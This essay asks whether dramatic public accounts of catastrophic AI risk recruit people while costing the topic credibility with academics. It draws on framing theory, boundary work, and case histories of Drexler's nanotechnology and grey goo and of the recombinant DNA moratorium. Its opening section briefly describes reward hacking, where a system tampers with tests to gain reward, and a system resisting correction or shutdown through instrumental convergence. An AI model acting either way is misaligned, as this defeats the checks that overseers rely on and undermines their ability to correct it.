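# How popular framings of catastrophic AI risk affect its credibility with academics

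## The question, the terms and what would count as an answer

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting human disempowerment or extinction. Existential risk covers only the most extreme of these outcomes, which are human extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment. People might cause catastrophic harm deliberately, for instance by using an AI system to design a weapon, but most of the public argument concerns loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended and they cannot stop it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the worry to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines with general, human-like ability as a threat to humanity's survival. The worry has since reached official research agendas such as the Singapore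 AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has a section on "loss-of-control risk assessment" alongside sections on testing systems and predicting their effects.

Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. This is hard because developers cannot train a system directly on what they want, so they train it on something they can measure, such as a score or a human rater's approval. The system may then learn to raise the measure without doing the job. For example, a program rewarded when its code passes a set of tests might learn to tamper with the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is one of five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* credits with turning the philosophers' concerns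 into a technical agenda. The other four are harmful side effects, supervision of work that people cannot easily check, safe trial and error, and reliable behaviour in conditions unlike those of training. A researcher can work on any of the five without holding a view about extinction.

### The claim in two halves

Many people in and around AI safety believe that dramatic public accounts of AI catastrophe recruit readers, who change careers, give money or start a degree. They also believe that these accounts damage the subject's reputation among computer scientists, who come to see it as sensational and keep away. These claims concern different audiences, and either could be true without the other. A student who decides to retrain after reading a book about extinction is evidence for the first claim, while a professor who then declines to supervise that student's thesis because the topic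 sounds like a film plot is evidence for the second.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) starts from the observation that research on catastrophic AI risk and alignment often meets scepticism, even from experts. (P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) It is unclear how much of this scepticism comes from dramatic popular framings of the risk.

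Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, list three possible drawbacks of tying AI safety to existential risk. It may exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it from another angle, it could lead the public to think the field deals only with existential scenarios, and it could create resistance to safety measures among people who reject the predictions. These drawbacks remain hypotheses, because the literature review maps the topics of published safety papers and does not test how anyone reacts to the framing. All three also concern subject matter, so they would apply even to a calmly written paper about extinction.

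### What counts as a framing

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard definition, which is that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text. A frame typically includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. In Entman's example, the American news media used a Cold War frame when they presented foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression and commended American support for the other side. A popular framing of AI risk is the way a writer or speaker presents it to a general audience, including the vocabulary, scenario, emotional tone and stated certainty.

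Loss of control can be framed in very different ways. The extinction framing fits into a book title, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies," which Ananya Karanam quotes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as one researcher's description of the danger. The technical framing is roughly that training may leave a system with an objective other than the intended one. Staying switched on usually helps to achieve any objective, so a capable enough system has a reason to resist correction. This is an example of instrumental convergence, which Field calls a fundamental concept in AI safety. It is the idea that advanced systems are likely to settle on some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are.

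The story and the technical version differ in the problem they define and the remedy they suggest, which are two of Entman's four functions of framing. In the story, the problem is everyone's death and the implied remedy is to build nothing. In the technical version, the problem is a gap between intended and learned objectives, and the natural remedy is research. The story also includes claims that are absent from the technical version: that the failure will happen, that it will kill everyone, and that no builder will escape it. A computer scientist can therefore consistently accept the technical version and reject the story.

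Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, distinguish equivalence framing, which puts logically identical information in different words, from emphasis framing, which changes the content. The classic example of equivalence framing describes one disease programme either as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 die. An AI counterpart would be "a one in ten chance of extinction" and "a nine in ten chance of no extinction". The distinction matters for experiments because, they warn, any effect of emphasis framing may simply reflect a more persuasive message. Nearly everything that people call a framing of AI risk is emphasis framing.

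### Credibility, boundary work and hype

A topic has academic credibility when researchers accept it as a proper subject of study. This shows in what researchers say when asked, what journals and conferences publish, whom departments hire and what funders pay for. A topic can have some of these kinds of support without the others. For example, it can attract grants while most of a department still thinks it silly.

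In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn finds no stable criteria that separate science from everything else, and instead studies how people draw the line. His earlier paper, *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), defines this boundary work as scientists attributing selected characteristics to science in order to build a social boundary that excludes some activities. Boundary work wins scientists authority and career opportunities, denies both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protects research from political interference.

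One of his cases is phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal character, which Edinburgh's anatomists opposed in the early nineteenth century. They accused its advocate George Combe of having religious and political ambitions, proposing theories too vague to test, and appealing to popular opinion rather than to experts. Combe did appeal to the public, telling audiences in 1818 to observe nature for themselves. The philosopher William Hamilton answered that an ignorant public could not judge the finer points. Edinburgh University also denied Combe its chair of Logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and Combe failed to get a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. But Hamilton had also run experiments that appeared to contradict one of Combe's hypotheses. Boundary work can have good reasons behind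 it, so finding it does not show that the excluded people deserved better treatment.

Similar language turns up in arguments about AI. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an editorial letter in the machine-learning newsletter The Batch, describes AI takeover scenarios as "based less on science than science fiction". Conversely, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often treat work on algorithmic bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal to AI safety or outside it. The paper proposes that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems belongs to the field.

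Hype means claims about a technology, hopeful or fearful, that go beyond what the evidence supports. *The hype effect*, a study of AI news, also applies the word to stories of both good and bad outcomes. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, keeps "hype" for inflated promises and calls inflated danger "alarmism". Under either usage, she argues, whether a claim is an inappropriate exaggeration depends partly on values, because the evidence a warning needs depends on the consequences of being wrong. Her example is Patricia Hunt, a biologist who noticed in the late 1990s that a chemical from plastic cages was damaging the eggs of her mice. Hunt warned the public despite thin evidence because manufacturers were using the same chemical in baby bottles, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. Two computer scientists who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe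 at one in a hundred could similarly disagree about whether a frightening book exaggerates, because they weigh the consequences of being wrong differently.

### How publicity might hurt a field, or help it

The fullest account of the damage is Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 study of young fields, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, published the study, and Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled that field. Two of them grew very slowly. One was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. The other was molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that place molecules precisely, which also led to the "grey goo" scare about self-copying machines.

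In both cases, advocates sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work. The attention they got irritated scientists in neighbouring fields, who saw a subject with no compelling results get more notice than their own and wrongly suspected that it had also brought in a lot of money. The advocates were also dismissive of these scientists, whom they might have recruited. The scientists then turned to boundary work, trying to keep the advocates out of their fields. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, cryobiologists passed over colleagues with ties to cryonics for promotion in their professional societies and changed the bylaws to keep others from joining. For AI risk, the neighbouring scientists are machine-learning researchers, who review the papers and supervise the doctorates.

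A field's credibility can also suffer because of the groups associated with it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected the results of a large poll of AI researchers leaned towards alarm. It also noted that the pollsters had received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a pessimistic view of AI's future. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say the same association worries people who build safe systems but don't share the movement's philosophy or forecasts.

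Past warnings may also affect credibility. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" in which nobody listens when truly general AI arrives. Strictly, a prediction can't fail unless it has a date, and many warnings about AI give only a probability, but listeners may still count them as failures. Intemann argues that exaggeration can erode trust in scientists even when nobody believes it.

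Publicity can also help. New research needs people and money, and Intemann allows that generating enthusiasm may be necessary to get them. Muehlhauser found that the obvious methods of building a field often work. He lists workshops, fellowships and professorships for academic research, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for advocacy. That division fits the two-part claim fairly well.

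Publicity may also make researchers more willing to speak up. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023, ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its introduction notes that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it aims to create common knowledge that many experts share that concern. A researcher who worries privately but expects colleagues to scoff will keep quiet, and a public list of eminent signatories changes that expectation. If this happens often enough, publicity raises academic standing, and the second half of the claim is wrong about the direction of the effect. The effects may also change over time. Publicity might irritate academics in the first month but lead, some years later, to technical papers by people it drew in.

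### Four things that change together

Public warnings about AI differ in manner, content, messenger and date. Manner is how the author presents the claim, and content is the claim itself, which can range from a flaw in training to the death of everyone. The messenger may be a professor in the field, a company executive or an outsider with a blog. The date determines what AI systems could do when people heard the warning. Each of the four could change what computer scientists think of the subject, and in practice warnings rarely differ in only one of them.

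The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement makes an extreme claim in plain wording, and famous people signed it. If academics took it more seriously than a lurid book, the reason could be the wording or the signatories. Timing also makes the effect of framing hard to isolate. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and a run of public alarms followed within weeks, so a computer scientist who changed position that summer could have been responding to the alarms or to the model.

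The content of a field's claims is the main difficulty in interpreting historical cases. Suppose that researchers either accept a field or reject it. One theory is that dramatic framing damages a field's standing even when its central claim is plausible. Another is that only the claim's plausibility matters.

| | Sober framing | Dramatic framing |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible claim** | Acceptance on both theories | Rejection if drama costs standing; acceptance if only plausibility counts |
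| **Implausible claim** | Rejection on both theories | Rejection on both theories |

A failed field with dramatic advocates and a doubtful claim belongs in the bottom right of the table, where the theories both predict failure, so its failure is not evidence that the drama did harm. Muehlhauser concedes that doubts about whether anyone could ever revive a frozen body or build a molecular assembler may entirely explain the slow growth of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Distinguishing the theories requires cases where dramatic advocates made a plausible claim. Real cases fit the table less neatly, because drama might slow a doubtful field further, or lower experts' opinion of a claim before they have read the technical work. Researchers also disagree about whether the claim about AI belongs in the plausible or the doubtful row.

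### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Historical precedents show the whole sequence, from the first popular warning to funding decisions years later. But there are few of them, and they differ in many ways at once. At Asilomar in 1975, for example, the biologists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) were the people who made it, so a comparison with Drexler involves differences in both who gave the warning and how they gave it. Studies of hype and advocacy in other sciences can isolate the effect of wording better, because an experimenter can present the same finding in stronger and weaker terms. However, these studies cover subjects other than AI risk, and they often measure the judgments of lay readers rather than academics.

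Experiments on lay readers of AI warnings provide some evidence about recruitment, although telling a researcher that one is worried is far less than changing careers. Experiments on AI researchers test the audience in the second half of the claim. If readers are randomly assigned texts and all respond in the same weeks, the state of the technology can't explain differences in their answers. The messenger and the content still could, unless the experimenter holds them fixed.

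Surveys show how many researchers hold an opinion at a given date, and repeated surveys show whether that number has changed, but not why. Computer scientists' public responses to successive alarms show their reasons, including whether they objected to the tone or to the claim, but these responses over-represent people who enjoy public argument.

Publication data show what researchers choose to work on and what reviewers accept, but they are incomplete. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, acknowledge that they captured only some preprints and left out the online forums where much of the discussion takes place. Paper counts are also poor evidence of motive, because a method for making image classifiers robust is counted the same way whether its author is worried about extinction or misread road signs.

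## Molecular nanotechnology: a popular warning that came before the technical work

In 1986 Eric Drexler, an engineer affiliated with MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published *Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers about machines that could build things molecule by molecule. These machines, which Drexler called assemblers, would hold reactive molecules in the right position to bond, and by repeating that step could build a large object with every atom in its planned place. They could also build more assemblers. According to *Nanotechnology*, a Chemical & Engineering News cover story (Baum, 2003), Drexler expected assemblers to bring manufacturing without pollution, near-immortality and the settlement of the solar system. But in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", Drexler also warned that self-copying assemblers and intelligent machines endangered human beings and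 all other life.

The threat readers remembered was grey goo. If self-copying assemblers escaped control, they might keep turning whatever they touched into more assemblers until nothing living remained. Drexler explained the warning eighteen years later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004). He had sketched a worst case because he feared the public would be too taken with benefits such as a cure for cancer to think about the dangers.

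Drexler published a paper on molecular engineering in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 1981, before the popular book. But his detailed argument, *Nanosystems*, only appeared in 1992, and it grew out of a doctoral thesis he finished in 1991. In the six years between the two books, the public had a vivid account of the technology, while chemists had little beyond the 1981 paper to check it against. Even *Nanosystems* contains calculations and designs rather than experiments. Drexler called this kind of work theoretical applied science, and its purpose was to show that a device breaks no physical law before anyone knows how to make it.

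Meanwhile, the popular version spread. Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to inform the public about the technology. In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) followed the field from 1986 to 2005 through 16 interviews, 52 issues of the institute's newsletter, 262 items from the journal *Science*, 12 congressional hearings and 327 press stories. They found that until 1991 the press mostly repeated Drexler's version, often in reviews of science fiction novels. The institute was generally pleased with the novels because they made the idea familiar. The few scientists who had heard of nanotechnology then also took it for science fiction.

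### How chemists came to use the word

Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese researcher, used the word "nanotechnology" before Drexler did, in 1974, to mean very precise machining, according to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999). Drexler made the word famous, and other scientists soon used it for something much broader. By October 1987, Britain's National Physical Laboratory was offering money for "nanotechnology", which it defined as making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres in size. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre.) That definition covered a great deal of existing chemistry, physics and materials science, none of which required an assembler.

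The most prominent scientist to take up the word was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. In 1991 Smalley read *Engines of Creation*, Drexler's popular book full of immortality and doom, and he later told Drexler that it was "the trigger event" for his own work in nanotechnology. He spoke at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997, but went on to become Drexler's most damaging critic. The book's influence on him is quite good evidence for one half of the claim about dramatic accounts, that they recruit researchers.

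By November 1998 Foresight's conference had about 300 registered attendees, more than 120 of them from universities or government laboratories. Drexler used a lunchtime speech there to attack his critics. He recalled that his mentor, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, had advocated rudeness as a way to advance science, then said there was no controversy about nanotechnology because only his side had a case. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers in the room were clearly annoyed, and that one said, "I don't believe in anyone's utopia." George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, credited Drexler with imagination but thought enthusiasm for the ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise grew. The promises put both of them off, and neither mentioned grey goo.

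Computer scientists were more receptive. *Nanosystems* won an American publishers' award for the best computer science book of 1992, and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox and a Foresight director, said that his colleagues were "very comfortable with the idea" of assemblers but that chemists and physicists would take longer to convince. The difference may reflect prejudice among the chemists, who had a subject to defend, or it may equally be that the idea looked easiest to people who had never had to make a reaction work.

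Scientists meanwhile borrowed Drexler's rhetoric to raise money. In the late 1990s the federal budget for biomedical research was on course to double in five years, while support for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a nanotechnology programme was one way to get politicians excited about the physical sciences again. A physicist they interviewed recalled "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler" by researchers who wanted the funding. The researchers got it through the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research. President Clinton announced the initiative in January 2000, in a speech that quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on arranging atoms one by one. Feynman had raised the idea in a 1959 talk that few people remembered until Drexler presented it as the origin of his own work.

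### Joy's essay and the chemical objections

Three months later Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. He argued that nanotechnology, along with other new technologies, might wipe out humanity, and that research on it should stop. Joy had helped to build the Unix operating system, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. In November 2000 Science reported that researchers had at first shrugged off such fears and were now fighting back. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist, told the journal that "the research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe."

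Smalley replied in September 2001 with *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, in Scientific American. The subtitle gives his view of how soon Drexler's robots would arrive: "The simple answer is never." He had two objections, which he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

Chemical reactions happen in a region about a nanometre across, where several atoms move and rebond together. Smalley argued that to control the reaction completely, a machine would need a separate arm to hold each of these atoms. But the arms' "fingers" would be too fat to all fit in the region, because they are also made of atoms and can only be so thin. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms at the tip of an arm would bond with the atom they were carrying, and the arm often couldn't release it in the right place.

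Smalley also explained why Drexler's vision seemed to need machines that copy themselves. Otávio Bueno quotes his arithmetic in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*. An assembler that places a billion atoms a second would need 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or 19 million years, to make about 30 grams of a product, which might contain 6 × 10²³ atoms. But if the assembler itself consists of a billion atoms, it can copy itself in one second. The population then doubles every second, and after a minute there are 2⁶⁰ assemblers, or about 10¹⁸, which together could make the same 30 grams in 0.6 milliseconds. The same doubling that makes assemblers useful makes grey goo frightening, so it was hard to promote assemblers without bringing up grey goo.

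The chemical objections were older than the public scare, so chemists didn't invent them in 2000 to calm people who had read Wired. In November 1997 an interviewee in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* had already named fat fingers and sticky fingers as the obstacles to a universal assembler. The same person called the enthusiasts "a fan club" and added, laughing, "God love 'em!", but by 2001 chemists cared more about winning the argument.

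The alarm kept growing. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanomachines that escapes from a laboratory, came out in November 2002 with a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on nanotechnology research, citing the possible toxicity of new materials. *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* (Phillips, 2003) reported a fear that nanotechnology would go the way of genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until European activists turned the public against it. The ETC Group, under an earlier name, had coined the word "terminator" for Monsanto's sterile seeds, and Monsanto dropped its plans to sell them after the outcry.

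### The exchange of December 2003

Drexler had published an open letter challenging Smalley to defend the finger arguments. On 1 December 2003, Chemical & Engineering News printed it with three more letters, two by Smalley and one by Drexler.

Drexler first replied that Smalley had attacked a machine nobody proposed. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, and the atoms inside a molecule don't need fingers to hold them because their bonds already do. Living cells already do this kind of work. Enzymes speed up particular reactions by holding molecules in the right arrangement, and ribosomes build proteins one unit at a time. This is a fair reply to the 2001 article, because Smalley had written there about picking up single atoms.

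Smalley then changed the objection. He agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work only in water. A machine that relied on them couldn't make anything unstable in water, he argued, and biology has never produced silicon crystals, steel or titanium. If the machine worked without water, it would depend on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". Bueno notes that researchers had already studied chemical and biological processes outside water, so Drexler had a possible reply to the point about chemistry without water, but he didn't use it.

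Instead Drexler described a factory of conveyors and positioning devices under computer control, with no enzymes or roaming robots. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and collide at random, but in the factory they would meet only where the machinery brought them together, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If some combination gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different conditions or a different thing to make.

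Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually not the one you wanted, because the atoms have to move along a particular path and a simple push can't steer them all. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

By this point they were arguing about who had to prove what. Drexler thought it was enough to show that a design broke no law of physics, while Smalley wanted chemistry that somebody could carry out. Bueno, a philosopher, concludes that they shared no standard by which either could lose the argument. He leans towards Smalley's demand for laboratory results because both men agreed that nobody could build an assembler without suitable instruments, but he adds that this doesn't establish Smalley's criticism of the design. The letters leave the main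 question open, because neither man showed whether the list of usable reactions was short, as Smalley held, or long, as Drexler did.

In his last letter, Smalley then turned from chemistry to children's fears. He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston, who had been invited to write essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Of the best 30, which he read, nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of those writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to join him in showing children that there would be no such monster. Thirty prize essays are weak evidence of what children believed, and the children's fear has no bearing on whether an assembler would work, but if assemblers are impossible, as Smalley argued, the fear is needless. According to Baum, Smalley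 also believed that speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology, and Drexler accused him in print of trying to protect funding by making false claims of impossibility.

*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) argues that Chemical & Engineering News and similar magazines also played some part, by turning a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed camps because a fight attracts readers. Both men were doing boundary work in a contest that editors had set up.

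### The Act and the missing study

Two days after the letters appeared, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law. An earlier version of the bill had ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's newer name for his proposal, was technically feasible. The final text, as reprinted by the National Academies Press, orders a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them, which chemists could already achieve. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, complained in 2004 that the change gutted the study. It reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field, had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to get the original study removed. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked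 the people who objected as "denizens of their mom's basements".

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, carried out the study in its 2006 review of the Initiative and looked beyond self-assembly. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes its conclusion that the reliability of molecular manufacturing systems is very hard to predict, and that "verifiable experimentation to support such prediction does not appear to exist". The council described the theoretical studies as "visionary engineering analysis" and said that experiments would be appropriate to find out what the approach could do. This supported Smalley's complaint that Drexler had calculations and no results, but not the claim that molecular manufacturing would "never" work.

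### Drexler's retreat from grey goo

By then Drexler had tried to withdraw the scenario himself. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe exponential manufacturing" in the journal Nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) reprints the abstract. Phoenix and Drexler argued that a desktop-sized factory could be highly productive without any free-living replicators. Its parts couldn't move about on their own, feed on natural materials or mutate, and a component removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. They accepted that somebody could still build a runaway replicator, though it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to do it, and they wanted to ban it. They considered weapons a more serious danger, because weapons would be easier to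 make and would attract more investment.

Drexler complained that same month that grey goo had overshadowed everything else. Scientists who wanted to separate their work from the scare had denied that the original ideas were possible, and the resulting quarrel had "hindered research and discussion". Asked what he would do differently, Drexler said it would still have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks. But he would have picked a less catchy name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which he thought would have drawn less attention. He would also have started sooner to describe the technology as a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer.

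Drexler had lived with the consequences of his framing, and his opinion about it is unusually clear. He would have kept the warning and changed the vocabulary and the image. That opinion is hard to test, because the design had changed along with the image. The early proposals relied on small self-copying machines, so a reader who worried about them in 1986 had understood the book correctly.

### The name, the money and the people

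The scientists kept the name "nanotechnology", and by the early 2000s it covered better semiconductors, drug delivery, sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers. Peterson had complained as early as 1998 that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding", and Foresight switched to "molecular nanotechnology" and then to "molecular manufacturing".

They also got the government funding. Phillips gives US spending on nanotechnology research as £268 million in 1997, £374 million in 2002 and £484 million in 2003. Under the 2003 Act, federal spending was due to pass a billion dollars a year by 2008. Drexler's group received nothing from the government, although at the 1998 conference he had joked that no federal agency had ever turned him down, since he hadn't applied to any.

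People from Foresight were still part of the policy discussion in 2003. Merkle had testified to Congress in 1999, and Peterson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified in April 2003, at a hearing that dealt more with long-term dangers than with the toxicity of nanomaterials. But no futurists took part in the Initiative's main workshop on social implications that December, and Granqvist and Laurila found none at later hearings. In 2005 Foresight relaunched itself with more attention to near-term applications. Smalley died that October. Drexler later moved to Oxford and wrote about advanced AI.

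As of 2026, nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose assembler or a nanofactory. Some of the science that Drexler hoped would lead to them has succeeded under other names. His 1981 paper proposed building molecular machines out of designed proteins, and work on computational protein design earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The 2016 prize went to chemists who built molecular machines, including Fraser Stoddart, who had given a keynote at Foresight's 1995 conference. But these machines mostly work in solution and are far from a factory that makes arbitrary products by putting each molecule in place.

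### Why the field stayed small

Luke Muehlhauser, in a study for Open Philanthropy, tentatively blames the advocates' early pursuit of a popular audience and their contempt for neighbouring sciences, which led scientists in those fields to shut them out. The sequence above fits this fairly well. Muehlhauser writes that President George W. Bush created the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2003, but the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) confirms that it began in 2000; what Bush signed in 2003 was the Act. Chemists had therefore doubted assemblers, taken over the word "nanotechnology" and secured a national programme before Joy's essay appeared, so the panic about grey goo can't explain those events. It could help to explain why the remaining links broke in 2003.

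His second case, cryonics, is a similar story of exclusion. According to the cryonicist whose account he relies on, cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, urged California's funeral regulator to shut cryonics down, and called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. But cryonics is not a separate test of the theory, because it overlapped with nanotechnology. Merkle was a director of Alcor, a cryonics organisation, and Drexler sat on its scientific advisory board. Cryonicists were counting on nanomachines to repair the frozen bodies, and the connection put mainstream researchers off Foresight.

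Muehlhauser's more successful cases also suggest that a field can succeed despite being popularized or causing friction. Bioethicists annoyed doctors but still took over the teaching of medical ethics, largely because American doctors had neglected it. Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* reached a mass audience through Reader's Digest in 1945, and the free-market movement later won academic posts and Nobel prizes, though it had rich backers. Drexler had neither a neglected subject nor rich backers. Muehlhauser calls these rough impressions and is very uncertain whether the quarrels made much difference.

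Competition for money and for control of the word "nanotechnology" explains the timing better than the popular book does. In 1990 chemists could ignore Drexler because he was no threat to them. By 2000 they had a large programme under a name the public associated with him, and they needed to control what it meant. Granqvist and Laurila make roughly this argument, saying that the popular story helped scientists win political support and later threatened them. They also place Smalley among those who dismissed the futurists' vision as scary or a fantasy. They cite his written testimony for a hearing that prepared the way for the Initiative in June 1999, ten months before Joy's essay.

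Personal hostility seems less important. Drexler was rude to chemists in 1998, and Smalley was cutting in his last letter of 2003. But in 1999 Smalley still said that Drexler "had a tremendous effect on the field through his books", and he opened his first letter of 2003 with an apology and thanks.

Fear of regulation was real and, given the example of genetically modified food, reasonable. The prediction turned out wrong, at least in the short run, since funding rose throughout the scare. The scare also had some useful effects on policy. It helped bring ethical and social questions into government-sponsored research, and scientists who wanted to steer attention away from grey goo talked more about whether nanoparticles were toxic. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice, argued that about a tenth of nanotechnology spending should go to toxicology.

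The remaining explanation is that assemblers are infeasible, which Muehlhauser concedes may explain everything. Infeasibility accounts for the chemists' doubts in the 1990s. The forty years without an assembler also support it, but less than they seem to, because few people with money or laboratories tried to build one. Infeasibility doesn't explain why an industry group lobbied against a study that might have settled the matter, unless the group feared that even an official inquiry would make the idea look respectable. Infeasibility is also the biggest difficulty in comparing the case with AI, because Smalley never had to account for a working assembler, whereas computer scientists who doubted the warnings about AI have had to keep reassessing them as AI systems do more each year.

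## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria: warnings from inside the science

The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in the early 1970s first wrote to their own scientific leaders, about experiments that laboratories could already do. Drexler, by contrast, wrote for the general public about machines that chemists doubted anyone could build.

To make recombinant DNA, biologists use enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences and leave short loose ends. Two pieces with matching ends will stick together, even if they come from different organisms. Biologists can therefore insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own, and the gene multiplies with the bacterium.

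Recombinant DNA experiments usually used *Escherichia coli*, which Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* calls perhaps the best-understood species in the world, including humans. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges DNA with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If a biologist gave it a gene for a toxin, for antibiotic resistance, or from a virus that causes tumours, the gene might leave the laboratory in someone's gut and spread.

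Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, faced this objection early. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack worried about Berg's work with SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes. Berg couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he postponed the work. Many newcomers to this research were biochemists like him, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned microbiologists' safety habits.

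By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a plasmid with an antibiotic resistance gene into *E. coli*, and the gene worked there. Cohen recalls in *The Manipulation of Genes* that they went on to add genes from an unrelated bacterium and from a toad. Before any politician took up the subject, they were calling the new molecules "chimeras", after the mythical monster with a lion's head, a goat's body and a serpent's tail.

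### Two letters and a pause

Scientists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids discussed these experiments in June 1973. A majority voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about their concern, and a narrower majority voted to publish the letter. The co-chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll (1973), wrote it in under a page, without describing an epidemic or making a prediction. They said that "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature" might result, that some hybrid molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public, and that the Academy should set up a study committee.

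The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its own letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in Science in July 1974 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, to study the hazards and write guidelines, and it proposed an international meeting.

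The eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would delay or even end some worthwhile research. Several of them were doing this research, so the pause would restrict their own work too. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says every laboratory observed the pause.

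### Asilomar and what it left out

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists, met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where AI researchers later held their own meetings. The scientists had to decide whether to end the pause, and on what terms.

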